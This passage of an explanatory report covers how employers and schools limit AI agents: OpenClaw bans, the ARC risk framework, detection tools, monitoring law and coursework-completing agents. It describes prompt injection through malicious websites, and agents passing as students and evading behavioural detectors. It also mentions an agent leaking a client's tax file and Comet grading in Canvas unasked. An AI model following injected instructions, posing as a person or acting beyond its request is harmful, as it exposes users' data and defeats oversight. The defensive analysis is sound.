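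Surveys of workers mostly cover AI tools in general, not agents. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a survey by the careers site Resume Now of 1,020 employees, 76% of whom used AI tools they had found themselves. Many of them probably broke no rule, because 52% of respondents said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Only 21% had clear guidelines for their own role. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a different survey, in which two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned.

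Even anonymous surveys may underestimate AI use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

### Which agents have employers banned or approved?

Most of the publicly documented bans in 2026 concern OpenClaw, the free agent that Chinese authorities restricted. In February, the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted it. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) quotes Kakao as saying that it barred OpenClaw from its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". Meta also banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

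These fears had a practical basis. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many users had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet, where outsiders could read the agent's configuration. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* justifies that company's ban more broadly, on the grounds that OpenClaw can connect to email, change files, run commands and install extensions. The ban covers company devices, and staff may not connect a personal device running OpenClaw to the company's network.

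China's restrictions on state bodies varied in strictness. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), some bans also covered personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices required only prior approval. Several organisations also had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal.

None of these employers seems to have published figures on whether staff obeyed or whether security incidents fell. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite the warnings, but this refers to general use, not use inside the companies that banned it.

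Naver's ban didn't cover every agent. By June it had given Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation, which Anthropic says includes thousands of people. LG CNS was introducing Claude to thousands of employees in phases, and Samsung SDS was expanding its use, according to Edaily. These accounts come from Anthropic's launch of its Seoul office, so they show that the companies adopted Claude but not how well it worked.

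A plausible reason for treating the two agents differently is that a company can buy Claude Code under a business contract and manage its settings centrally, while any employee can install OpenClaw and connect it to whatever they like. Other companies saw a business opportunity in this, and Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* describes efforts to build versions of OpenClaw that employers would accept.

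Named employers that have banned agentic browsers are harder to find. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, recommended in December 2025 that employers block these browsers for now. One of its concerns was that employees might have the browser complete their mandatory security training.

### From a list of abilities to a policy

A policy that names only OpenClaw goes out of date when the next agent appears. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework instead starts from what an agent can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee developed it at the Singapore University of Technology and Design and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and describe it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025).

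The employer first lists the agent's capabilities, such as searching the internet, making payments, running code or sending official messages. It also lists the agent's parts, including its model, tools and memory, and describes how people control and monitor it. Khoo and colleagues give the example of Researcher, an imaginary agent that plans a research project, searches the web and writes a report. It can't open internal files or send anything to outsiders.

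Next, the employer identifies the risks of each item on the list. Each risk needs a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may fail by itself, someone outside may manipulate it, or one of its tools may break. For internet access, one risk is that a malicious website injects instructions into the agent. Khoo and colleagues provide a draft register of 46 risks to start from and consider 38 of them applicable to Researcher.

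The employer then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues give injection through malicious websites 4 for impact, because it could cause harm beyond the agent and damage the company's reputation. They give it 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done it in real cases and need no access to the company's systems. The imaginary company acts on any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it would act on this one.

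Finally, the employer chooses controls for the risks that remain. For malicious websites, the framework's controls include scanning inputs for injections, filtering web content before the model reads it, and using a search service that returns structured results instead of copying whole pages. Controls come in three levels: essential for every agent, standard, and recommended for high-risk agents. Khoo and colleagues end up with 10 risks and 17 controls for Researcher. No list of controls removes all risk, so the employer must then judge whether what remains is acceptable.

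A likelihood of 5 doesn't mean that most attacks succeed. The best-protected agents resist nearly all injections in their developers' browser tests, and an employer could reasonably give such a product a lower score. Under the two thresholds, a catastrophic risk with scores of 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would drop off this company's list, while a moderate one with 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would stay on it. So an employer should review every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

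The published example also has mistakes. According to the text, 10 risks remain, but only 9 are marked as relevant in the detailed scores, and some of the risk numbers in the text don't exist in the register. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework empirically, so nobody knows whether employers that use it have fewer incidents. It is still a useful checklist, because people who use it have to write down what an agent can do before they discuss whether it is safe.

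Maya's accountancy firm, whose agent emailed a client's tax file to a thief, might have scored prompt injection 5 for impact, because one leaked file could cost more than the firm could pay, and 4 for likelihood. Moving client files to a second agent with no web access would lower the impact of a malicious website to perhaps 2. The second agent could still read a malicious document that a client had forwarded, so it also shouldn't be able to send email on its own.

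The firm's policy could then fit on one page:

| Work | Rule |
|---|---|
| Searching the public web | Use the approved research agent, and keep client names out of searches |
| Reading client files | Use the separate file agent, which has no web access and can't send email |
| Writing to clients | An agent may write a draft, but an employee checks and sends it |
| Payments and tax filings | An employee makes them |
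| Personal assistants such as Muse | Never connect them to work email or files |
| Any other agent | Ask the named manager, who replies within three working days |

The firm also needs a record of each approved agent. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends a register that lists each agent's purpose, business and technical owners, data, and permissions. The firm should also have a way to report incidents and a switch that stops the agent. For a firm of ten people, a spreadsheet and one responsible manager may be enough.

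### What each control can stop

| Means of enforcement | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Risky use by people who know the rules and accept them | People who ignore the rules, and mistakes by approved agents | Time for training and questions |
| Managed devices and browsers | Unapproved installations and agents built into the browser | Personal devices and agents in a provider's cloud | Licences, IT staff, and delays when someone needs new software |
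| Network blocks | Connections from the office to listed AI services | Home networks, unlisted services, models on the laptop itself, and harmful actions on permitted sites | Upkeep of the list, and approved tools that stop working |
| Separate agent accounts with least privilege | Access to anything outside the agent's task | Misuse of access the task needs, and agents that use an employee's own login | Setting up and reviewing an account for each agent |
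| Approval for irreversible actions | Mistakes that the reviewer can recognise | Requests that people approve out of habit | Delays and the reviewer's attention |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but they help people find and undo harm | Activity outside the systems that keep logs | Storage, time to review them, and staff privacy |

Giving agents their own accounts is probably the best place to start. This limits the damage if a web page hijacks an agent or the agent misunderstands a request. It also makes it clear who did what. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's login, every later log shows its actions as that person's. In a survey for the security company Aembit, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

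Setting up new permissions for every agent takes work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) suggests reusing a company's existing rules, so that an employee's AI assistant can open the same documents as the employee. This saves work but often gives the agent far more access than it needs. For example, a finance director's AI assistant could read the payroll even when its task was to find a restaurant. The employer can use the director's permissions as an upper limit and then remove whatever the task doesn't require. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a stricter approach: issuing a credential only for the specific action the agent is about to take.

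Network blocks are much less precise. A rule that lets an agent connect to a payment service doesn't control whom the agent pays or how much. The employer has to set those limits in the payment system, for example by capping the agent's account at $500 a month. Checks inside the agent's program are weaker because the team that builds the agent can change them, and a fault in the program may disable them.

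Many controls on company laptops don't affect assistants such as Muse and dots, because these run on their providers' computers. An employee could connect one to work email from a phone at home. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace let administrators restrict which outside apps can connect to work accounts. Administrators can also refuse sign-ins from devices the company doesn't manage, which should stop a cloud agent that has the employee's password. Neither setting prevents someone from forwarding a document to a personal account and giving it to an agent there.

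Many employers rely on human approval. In the Alliance's survey for Token, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier ones. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required a person's approval and only 11% blocked the action automatically. Anthropic's approval experiment suggests asking for approval only at a few important steps. An automatic block is safer for actions the agent should never take, such as deleting the payroll.

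### Searching for hidden agents

Canale and Soulis built a free program, Agent Detector, to find unapproved agents on Windows laptops. Ordinary software inventories list installed products, so they miss an agent written in a few dozen lines of code. Network tools may record a connection to an AI service without showing which program made it. Agent Detector combines several clues, including which programs are running, which AI services they contact and whether they also run commands on the computer.

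Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs, including some that behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. They repeated the test five times on one computer. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and raised no false alarms. Two simpler methods, based only on how programs behaved, each wrongly flagged 4 of the 9 ordinary programs. An employer that used such a method on its programmers could accuse them of using AI when they were only installing software.

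Agents would be harder to detect in real offices, because the researchers had corrected some of the program's errors using the same test cases and scanned for each agent seconds after it started. In a separate test, a scan at a random moment caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. Some connections remain identifiable for just one to five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss them. The program also can't detect agents that run in the cloud or inside a virtual machine on the laptop. A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that an employee isn't using an agent.

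When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user the company's policy and asks them to acknowledge it, but doesn't block the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know that a policy exists. A notice seems sensible as a first warning, but it won't stop an agent that is already copying client files. An employer needs a faster response for that, such as suspending the account the agent is using.

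### How far may an employer monitor its staff?

An employer that monitors agents also monitors the people who use them. An hourly scan that records only tool names will show, over a few weeks, when each employee works with an agent. Full logs can reveal far more, such as a message about an employee's health that the agent read while sorting their inbox.

The GDPR applies to this monitoring too. Canale and Soulis think a private employer would usually rely on its legitimate interest in security as its legal basis. Public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks, so they need another. Consent rarely works, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The employer must tell staff what it collects. Canale and Soulis also advise employers to assume that a program scanning every laptop each hour needs the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.

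In France, an employer can't use a device to collect information about employees without telling them beforehand, and a company with at least 50 staff must first consult its works council, a body that represents employees. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Canale and Soulis infer that employers should record which tools people use but not what they type.

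US employers generally have more freedom to monitor work devices, but some states require notice. New York, for example, requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email or internet use. Monitoring personal phones is harder to justify anywhere, because they contain so much private information. An employer can usually protect itself less intrusively by restricting which devices can connect to its accounts.

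### Do bans push use out of sight?

Security vendors often say that bans backfire. Okta executive Harish Peri, for example, told Human Resources Director that they tend to drive AI use further out of view instead of stopping it. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, also predicts that employees would respond to a ban by switching to other tools, possibly ones that nobody has checked. Neither source measured what happened after a ban. The study found no significant difference in use between types of policy, except that people whose employers set limits reported slightly more uses.

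Interviews give better evidence that some people evade bans. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used generative AI at companies that prohibited it. Three used personal laptops to avoid leaving traces on work devices. One supervisor had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use. This suggests that a company can have a strict ban while its managers quietly allow exceptions.

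The study also shows that a ban can be unfair even if it applies to everyone. Participants described a choice between secretly using AI and working more slowly than their colleagues. A ban on agentic browsers could be similarly hard on someone who can't easily use a mouse. In the UK and the US, disability law may require an employer to consider an exception, and the policy should explain how to ask for one.

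A ban may still reduce an employer's total risk if it persuades most people to stop using an agent and only a few to hide their use, especially if the agent has serious security flaws. The case against a ban is strongest when the ban covers every agent and staff have no approved alternative. Naver bars OpenClaw but provides another agent, which gives programmers less reason to break the rule, although nobody has published evidence of how many still do.

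### What if someone breaks the rules?

When a limit is broken, an employer should first find out whether a person chose to break it. An agent may have acted without asking, a web page may have hijacked it, or a software update may have switched it on. If the agent used the employee's login, the employer may not be able to distinguish any of these from a deliberate act using the company's logs.

A detector's report isn't enough by itself either. On the researchers' own computer, Agent Detector listed background services from two AI applications as active, although the user had last opened one of them eighteen days earlier. The acknowledgement notice has a similar weakness, because it records a click from an account without proving who clicked.

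Courts also consider how an employer gathered its evidence. A Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu in 2007 for breaking its rules by sending personal messages from a work account. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of its monitoring. A rule against using an agent therefore doesn't automatically justify reading everything the employee and the agent wrote.

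In the UK, an official code on discipline expects employers to investigate, explain the allegation, hold a meeting and allow an appeal. In the United States, private-sector employers can usually dismiss employees without giving a good reason, though discrimination law and union agreements still apply. Even where the law allows it, instant dismissal for a first mistake may be a bad idea, because other employees would learn to hide their agents, and the employer needs to hear quickly when an agent has leaked a file.

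A fairer policy would give staff a few weeks to report existing agents without punishment, then judge violations by what the person knew and did. An employee whose browser gained an agent in an update may only need help turning it off, while one who connects Muse to client email after reading a clear rule against it has taken a deliberate risk.

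## How can schools and universities set and enforce limits?

Schools and universities can enforce limits on agents when they supervise the work, but they have little control over what students do on their own laptops at home. An agent can log in as a student, read the course, take the quizzes and submit the essays. The companies behind Canvas and Blackboard, two widely used learning management systems, say they can't reliably stop this, and nobody knows how many students do it. Software that looks for agent-like behaviour works well in the laboratory, but it would still flag innocent students. Changing how they assess students is therefore usually more dependable for schools and universities than trying to catch those who use agents.

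### A whole course without the student

A student who cheats with a chatbot has to open the assignment, copy the question and paste back the answer. An agent in the student's logged-in session does all of this itself. Anna Mills points out in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that the student may never find out what the assignment was. This weakens the common advice to prevent cheating by making coursework more interesting.

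In 2025, educators began publishing demonstrations of AI agents doing coursework. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a guide for teachers, describes one by David Wiley, in which OpenAI's agent signed in to Canvas, looked up what was due, completed a quiz and submitted a short piece of writing. Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin in California, tried Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas on quizzes and discussions. Tim Mousel showed that an agent could log in, find whatever was due and complete it. In another video, described in The Verge's *Ai agents cheating school students*, ChatGPT's agent did an icebreaker exercise for classmates, introducing itself as Yun Moh, the instructional designer who was testing it.

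These demonstrations show that agents can do such tasks, but not how reliably. Mills tested Comet in a free Canvas account with no real students, and a short video can't show what grade an agent would earn over a whole term.

Companies now sell agents that do students' coursework. 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* describes Einstein, whose developers say it attends lectures, writes papers and takes tests. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) describes Silent Student, which costs $11.99 to $49.99 a month. In the company's video, the agent completed a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and scored 8 out of 8. The company argues that most repetitive assignments take hours and teach little, and that students bear the final responsibility. It also reserves the right to close the accounts of professors who sign up.

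The fact that coursework is repetitive doesn't by itself justify giving it to an agent, because the repetition may be there to help students learn. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* explains that many online quizzes exist so that students can practise. A student who gives them to an agent may appear to be doing well until the first supervised exam.

In August 2026, the New York Times reported that some American students were having agents complete entire online courses. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT Home, the agents took quizzes, watched course videos, wrote papers and posed as the students in class discussions. Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, recalled wondering whether she was interacting only with robots.

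None of these sources gives the number of students who use agents this way. The figure in DeJager's (2026) headline, *84% of students use AI for homework*, covers AI in general, so it includes both students who ask a chatbot to explain fractions and those who have an agent complete a whole course. Some of the apparent students may also be fake. In *Block AI Agents from Logging in on Behalf of Students*, a request to Canvas's owner, Yun Moh warns that fraudsters can enrol fake students and have agents submit work to make them look real.

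### Why the learning management system struggles to tell

When an AI agent uses a student's account, Canvas receives the student's password and session, along with a user-agent string that often looks like ordinary Chrome. Gore and Burrett (2025) explain in *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* that agents fill in forms and click buttons just as a user would, so the learning management system cannot control them. Gore and Burrett wrote the paper for Anthology, the company behind Blackboard.

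A program can also reach Canvas through an API token, a key that lets software exchange data with Canvas without opening its pages. Colleges can eliminate student tokens, and *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a California Virtual Campus paper for the state's community colleges, recommends doing so except when a course absolutely needs them. But eliminating tokens does not stop an agent in a browser. A login code sent to the student's phone does not stop one either, since the student can enter the code and then let the agent take over.

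Instructure, which owns Canvas, acknowledges the difference. In *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, Renee Carney replied for the company that colleges can restrict tokens and use proctoring (remote supervision) or lockdown browsers for important exams. An Instructure spokesperson told The Verge that the company would never be able to block agents completely. Mills and others were dismayed that Instructure had marked Moh's earlier request "Will Not Consider", but the discussion below the request shows that a moderator closed it as a duplicate of a newer one. Still, Instructure does not seem to have released a blocking tool since. Wake Forest University's *InstructureCon 2026 Recap* (2026) lists new controls that help teachers define acceptable AI use in each course, but none that stop outside agents.

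Anthology's position is similar. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) says no vendor of learning technology can identify or block agents by itself. The company wants agent providers to sign their requests cryptographically, the method behind Web Bot Auth, and promises tools that would let colleges track signed agents. *LMS Says It Cannot Help You Stop AI Agents*, from The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, questions whether vendors are as helpless as they claim.

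Agent providers have shown little interest in helping schools set limits. According to IT Home's summary, they haven't stopped their agents from logging in to Canvas and Blackboard, and they have ignored educators' requests to make agents identify themselves there. Perplexity told the New York Times that identification would put students' privacy and security at risk. That objection is weak if a signature reveals only that software is acting, because the college already knows which student has logged in. It is stronger for disabled students who would rather not tell every teacher that they use automation. Companies that sell cheating services would also have no reason to add such a signature.

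### Can software recognise an agent by its behaviour?

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) is the best test so far. It used a purpose-built website to record typing, scrolling and mouse movements while seven agents and 56 undergraduates booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Most of the differences between agents and people were obvious. Agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's moved across the screen. Some agents pasted whole passages at once, and others typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys.

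A program trained on this behaviour identified almost every visitor correctly, with an F1 score of 0.9994 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of each kind of visitor the program found with the share of its labels that were right. But when the researchers tested it on a task it hadn't seen in training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. That matters for colleges because a chemistry quiz and a history essay involve very different typing and clicking.

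Adding browser and computer details, such as fonts and screen size, raised the score on unseen tasks to at least 0.93. This may not help much in a real course, because the undergraduates used their own computers while the agents ran on a few test machines or in the cloud. If a student does Monday's quiz by hand and lets Claude do Tuesday's on the same laptop, many of those details will be identical.

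Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that three of four detectors built to separate humans from bots classified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors identified every agent, even when it replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. However, the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while the agents did other tasks, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

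The traces also vary between studies. Wang and colleagues saw no continuous mouse movement from any agent, but *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the mouse from one click to the next and entered text character by character. A detector that looks for a pointer jumping between clicks could fail after one software update. None of these tests was run in a real course, and Moh's colleagues struggled to spot agents by behaviour such as very fast submissions.

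Blackboard's claim that nobody can reliably detect agents is somewhat too pessimistic about what is technically possible, since today's agents do leave traces. But a college needs far better evidence to punish someone than a website needs to show a visitor an extra puzzle.

### What a flag says about one student

A detector that sounds accurate can still be dangerous. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that students hand in 1,000 pieces of work, of which agents did 100. A detector that catches 80% of the agents' work and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would miss 20 pieces that agents did and flag 18 that they didn't.

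| | Agent did the work | Student did the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 flagged submissions, 18 are honest, so the chance that a flagged submission is honest is 18%. The 2% error rate is the chance that the detector flags an honest submission. A disciplinary panel that confuses the two will be much too confident that a flagged submission is dishonest.

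The second figure also depends on how many students cheat. If agents completed only 10 of the 1,000 submissions, the same detector would catch 8 of them and flag about 20 honest ones, so roughly 70% of its flags would be wrong. Many colleges punish students when misconduct is more likely than not. A flag alone would meet that standard in the first case but not in the second, and colleges don't know which case applies to them.

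An honest student's chance of being falsely flagged also grows over a term. If the student submits 30 pieces of work, each with an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes. If its errors were independent but equally frequent, both detectors would flag 64 of the agents' submissions and, on average, fewer than one honest submission. But if both look for missing mouse movements, they may flag the same 18 people, including anyone who navigates by keyboard. Repeated flags for the same student may not be independent either, because the way that student uses a computer may cause all of them.

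A detector's flag should therefore start an inquiry but not settle it. The teacher can look at drafts and notes, compare the work with what the student has done under supervision, and ask the student to explain it. Someone other than the accuser should decide the case, after the student has seen the evidence, including the detector's known error rate, and had a chance to answer it. The US Constitution requires part of this in public schools. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even a short suspension requires notice of the accusation and, if the student denies it, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond.

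An interview can also mislead, because a nervous student may explain honest work badly and another may have studied the agent's answer beforehand. An interview tests whether the student understands the work, which is often what the teacher cares about most, but it can't prove whether the student or an agent submitted it.

Many colleges have already tried to enforce limits with software that claims to recognise AI-written text. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities are turning away from it. Missouri's guide warns that paranoia threatens teaching at least as much as AI does.

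### Why colleges have less control than employers

An employer usually owns the laptop, manages the browser and can give an agent its own restricted account, but most university students own their devices and do much of their work at home. Gore and Burrett think real prevention is possible only where an institution controls the whole network or device. Some schools do this, but few universities can.

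Least privilege doesn't help much either. An employer can stop an agent from sending email and still get a useful report from it, but a college can't block a student's account from submitting quizzes, because the student needs to submit them. An employer may also be happy with a good report whoever wrote it, whereas a teacher learns nothing about the student from a perfect essay by an agent.

| Response | What it can prevent | What it misses | Who bears most of the cost |
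|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the syllabus | Use by students who didn't know it was cheating | Students who ignore the rules | Teachers, who have to explain and update them |
| Blocks on school devices and networks | Known agents on school laptops and campus Wi-Fi | Personal laptops, phones and home connections | Pupils with no other device |
| Lockdown browser or remote supervision | Most agents on the computer used for the test | A second device, and all work outside the test | Students who need assistive software or have no quiet room |
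| Supervised exam in person | Nearly all use of agents during the exam | Practice work beforehand | Remote students, and those with jobs or children |
| Oral questions | Credit for work the student can't explain | Students who study the agent's answer first | Teachers, and students who speak less easily than they write |
| Redesigned tasks | Work that an agent can finish without the student | Drafts and reflections that an agent can also write | Teachers |

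### Rules that mention agents

Clear rules take little effort to write, and some students need them. Fortune (2025) reported that Carnegie Mellon University had seen a large rise in AI-related violations, often by students who didn't know they had done anything wrong. The University of California, Berkeley gave its teachers three sample statements, one each for courses that require AI, ban it, or allow some use.

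A rule about "AI" may not make clear whether students can use agents. If a course lets students use AI to improve an essay, a student could argue that an agent that writes and submits the essay is only a more convenient form of the same help. Queen's University in Canada addressed this in May 2026 by treating the handing over of a whole assignment to AI as ghostwriting, even in courses that allow AI, according to The Korea Daily. Missouri suggests that teachers who permit other AI tools consider banning agents explicitly, and California Virtual Campus wants honesty policies to cover both agents and digital impersonation.

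A syllabus could include this rule: "You may discuss your ideas with a chatbot, but no software except assistive technology may open, answer or submit anything in Canvas for you." This makes the limit clear, but it won't deter a student who has already paid for Silent Student.

### Exams, conversations and different assignments

The University of Missouri System recommends paper tests for in-person courses and remote supervision for fully online ones. It also suggests moving assignments into class time. For small online courses, it proposes recordings of under five minutes in which students explain how they researched an essay or why they chose a wrong answer. In *The scope of the problem*, it acknowledges that lockdown browsers are not a complete solution. Mills adds that AI can now generate audio and video too, so a recording is weaker evidence than a live conversation.

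Some universities have returned to older methods. Princeton ended a tradition of unsupervised exams after an AI cheating scandal, according to IT Home's summary, and the University of Chicago's law school banned laptops, tablets and phones from first-year classes. Ma (2025) reports that Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, suggested reviving the medieval emphasis on oral teaching and examination. The main obstacle to oral exams is time. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, though a teacher could question a random sample instead, which would still require every student to prepare.

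Supervised work can also exclude the people online courses were meant to reach. Mills notes that 57% of California community college courses were fully online in 2023, and that many of the students have jobs or families that keep them from visiting a campus regularly. California Virtual Campus warns that a return to in-person or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults and disabled students. A college could reduce the burden by holding one or two supervised exams per course, offering evening sessions and test centres near students' homes, and keeping weekly quizzes as practice that counts little toward the grade.

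Redesigning assignments is attractive because it can also improve teaching. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded in August 2026 that AI could complete "almost" all of MIT undergraduates' written assignments (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). The committee wanted teachers to be able to change courses quickly, without "multi-committee, year-long review processes". The committee's finding is about what AI can write, so it applies equally to students who never use an agent. But it suggests that teachers are unlikely to find a take-home essay topic that is too hard for AI.

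More promising designs make students show their thinking. *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes that force students to show* (Tiku) describes a professor whose students play a supply chain game and then explain their decisions. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, Pisan (2026) removed exams from a University of Washington Bothell course and rebuilt it around exercises in class, reflective writing and a team project that students had to defend. The class exercises and the defence probably do the most to make students show their own thinking, since an agent can write a convincing reflection. Pisan's paper describes one group of students and doesn't show that they cheated less or learned more.

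### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI. Klein (2026) describes the scope of each district's restrictions in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

New York City banned AI-powered learning tools for elementary and middle school pupils for this school year, affecting nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total. Some pupils in special education and some English learners can still use AI if they need it to follow lessons. High schools may use a few approved tools in five pilot programmes, in no more than five classes per school. The city will switch off the generative AI parts of about 38 other products on school-issued devices, or drop the products if it can't. It also banned companion chatbots, which offer emotional support,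 for pupils of every age. As before, teachers may use AI cautiously to plan lessons, but not to determine a grade.

Los Angeles paused AI use by all its pupils, but only on devices the district owns. Its policy is broader than New York's because it includes every high school pupil, but narrower because it doesn't cover a family's own laptop.

Both policies cover generative AI in general, and neither can do much about agents that pupils use at home. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education non-profit Digital Promise, called New York's decision a "knee-jerk reaction" and argued that richer children would learn to use AI anyway. Some parents had the opposite complaint. Kelly Clancy, head of a parents' group, said that high school pupils in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech".

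### Pupils' data

A student's agent can read more than the student's own work. Missouri warns that an agent in Canvas may pick up the class roster, and it could also read what classmates wrote about their health or families in a discussion. Missouri therefore tells staff not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent and to ask students not to either, even in courses that teach agent use.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main US law on student records, limits what schools that receive federal money may disclose from those records without consent. Carney argued that agents in Canvas create no new exposure under this law. That is plausible when students show an agent their own grades, because the school hasn't disclosed anything. But the argument doesn't resolve the privacy concern for classmates whose posts end up on a provider's servers.

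The legal risk is greater when a teacher uses an agent. A teacher's account can give it access to a whole class's grades and perhaps records of disabilities. FERPA lets a school share such records with a company that does a job for it, but only if the school directly controls how the company uses them. A teacher's personal Comet or Muse account comes with no agreement giving the school that control. Missouri mentions a report that Comet, once inside Canvas, began grading and writing feedback without being asked.

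A US law on children's online privacy generally requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's permission before collecting their data. In the UK and the EU, a school is normally the controller of its pupils' data under the GDPR, so it should assess the risks before giving an agent access to their records. Any school can start safely by approving specific agents under a contract, keeping them away from grades and health records, and testing them in a course with only invented pupils.

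### Students who rely on automation

Students who can't use a mouse or type for long may control a computer by voice, or use software that fills in forms and moves between buttons. A behavioural detector could easily mistake them for agents, because missing mouse movements and text that appears all at once are two of the signs it uses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 56 undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behaviour.

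An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of students. Suppose that 20 of the 900 honest submissions in the earlier example come from students who use assistive software, and the detector flags 10 of them. It flags only 8 of the other 880. The overall rate is still 2%, but these students face a 50% chance of a false accusation each time they submit honest work.

Disability law in the US and the UK generally requires schools and universities to make reasonable adjustments. A blanket ban on automation could breach that duty, so a college should let students arrange exceptions before term starts, without having to explain their disability to every teacher. The exception should depend on what the software does. An agent that opens a quiz and enters the answers a student dictates gives the student access to the test, but one that also chooses the answers defeats the test's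 purpose. The same product may do both, so the college may need to provide a restricted version or a human helper for exams.

### Should schools teach students to use agents?

Many students will encounter AI agents at work, and a school that only bans agents gives students no practice in noticing the mistakes agents make. Some colleges now require lessons on AI. *'Question of our time'* (Armesto, 2026) describes a compulsory class for first-year students at Agnes Scott College in Georgia. Pisan's course did not mention AI in 2023 but required it in 2026. Students in that course also endorsed limits on their teacher, who must personally complete any AI-generated assignment before giving it to them.

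Agents can support study as well as replace it. Information for Practice's *Another Undergrad Is Trying to Disrupt College With AI* reports on Caden Chuang, a student at the University of Notre Dame who built an agent that connects to Canvas and identifies where a student is falling short. Chuang says this isn't cheating, and planning revision is different from doing the work. But the agent needs access to the student's Canvas account, so it still raises the worry about classmates' data.

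An AI tool meant to help students can lower their grades. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to 64th place. Activity in the learning management system fell even more. The tutor wasn't an agent that completed coursework, so the trial doesn't show how agents affect learning, but it suggests that a college should test any AI tool on a few classes before giving it to everyone.

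Schools can teach students about agents without allowing agents in graded work. A class could ask one to plan a trip using only public websites, with no accounts or personal details, then check every price and train time against the original pages. The teacher could also plant a hidden instruction on a practice page and see whose agent follows it. In class, students would then write and submit their own accounts of what went wrong.
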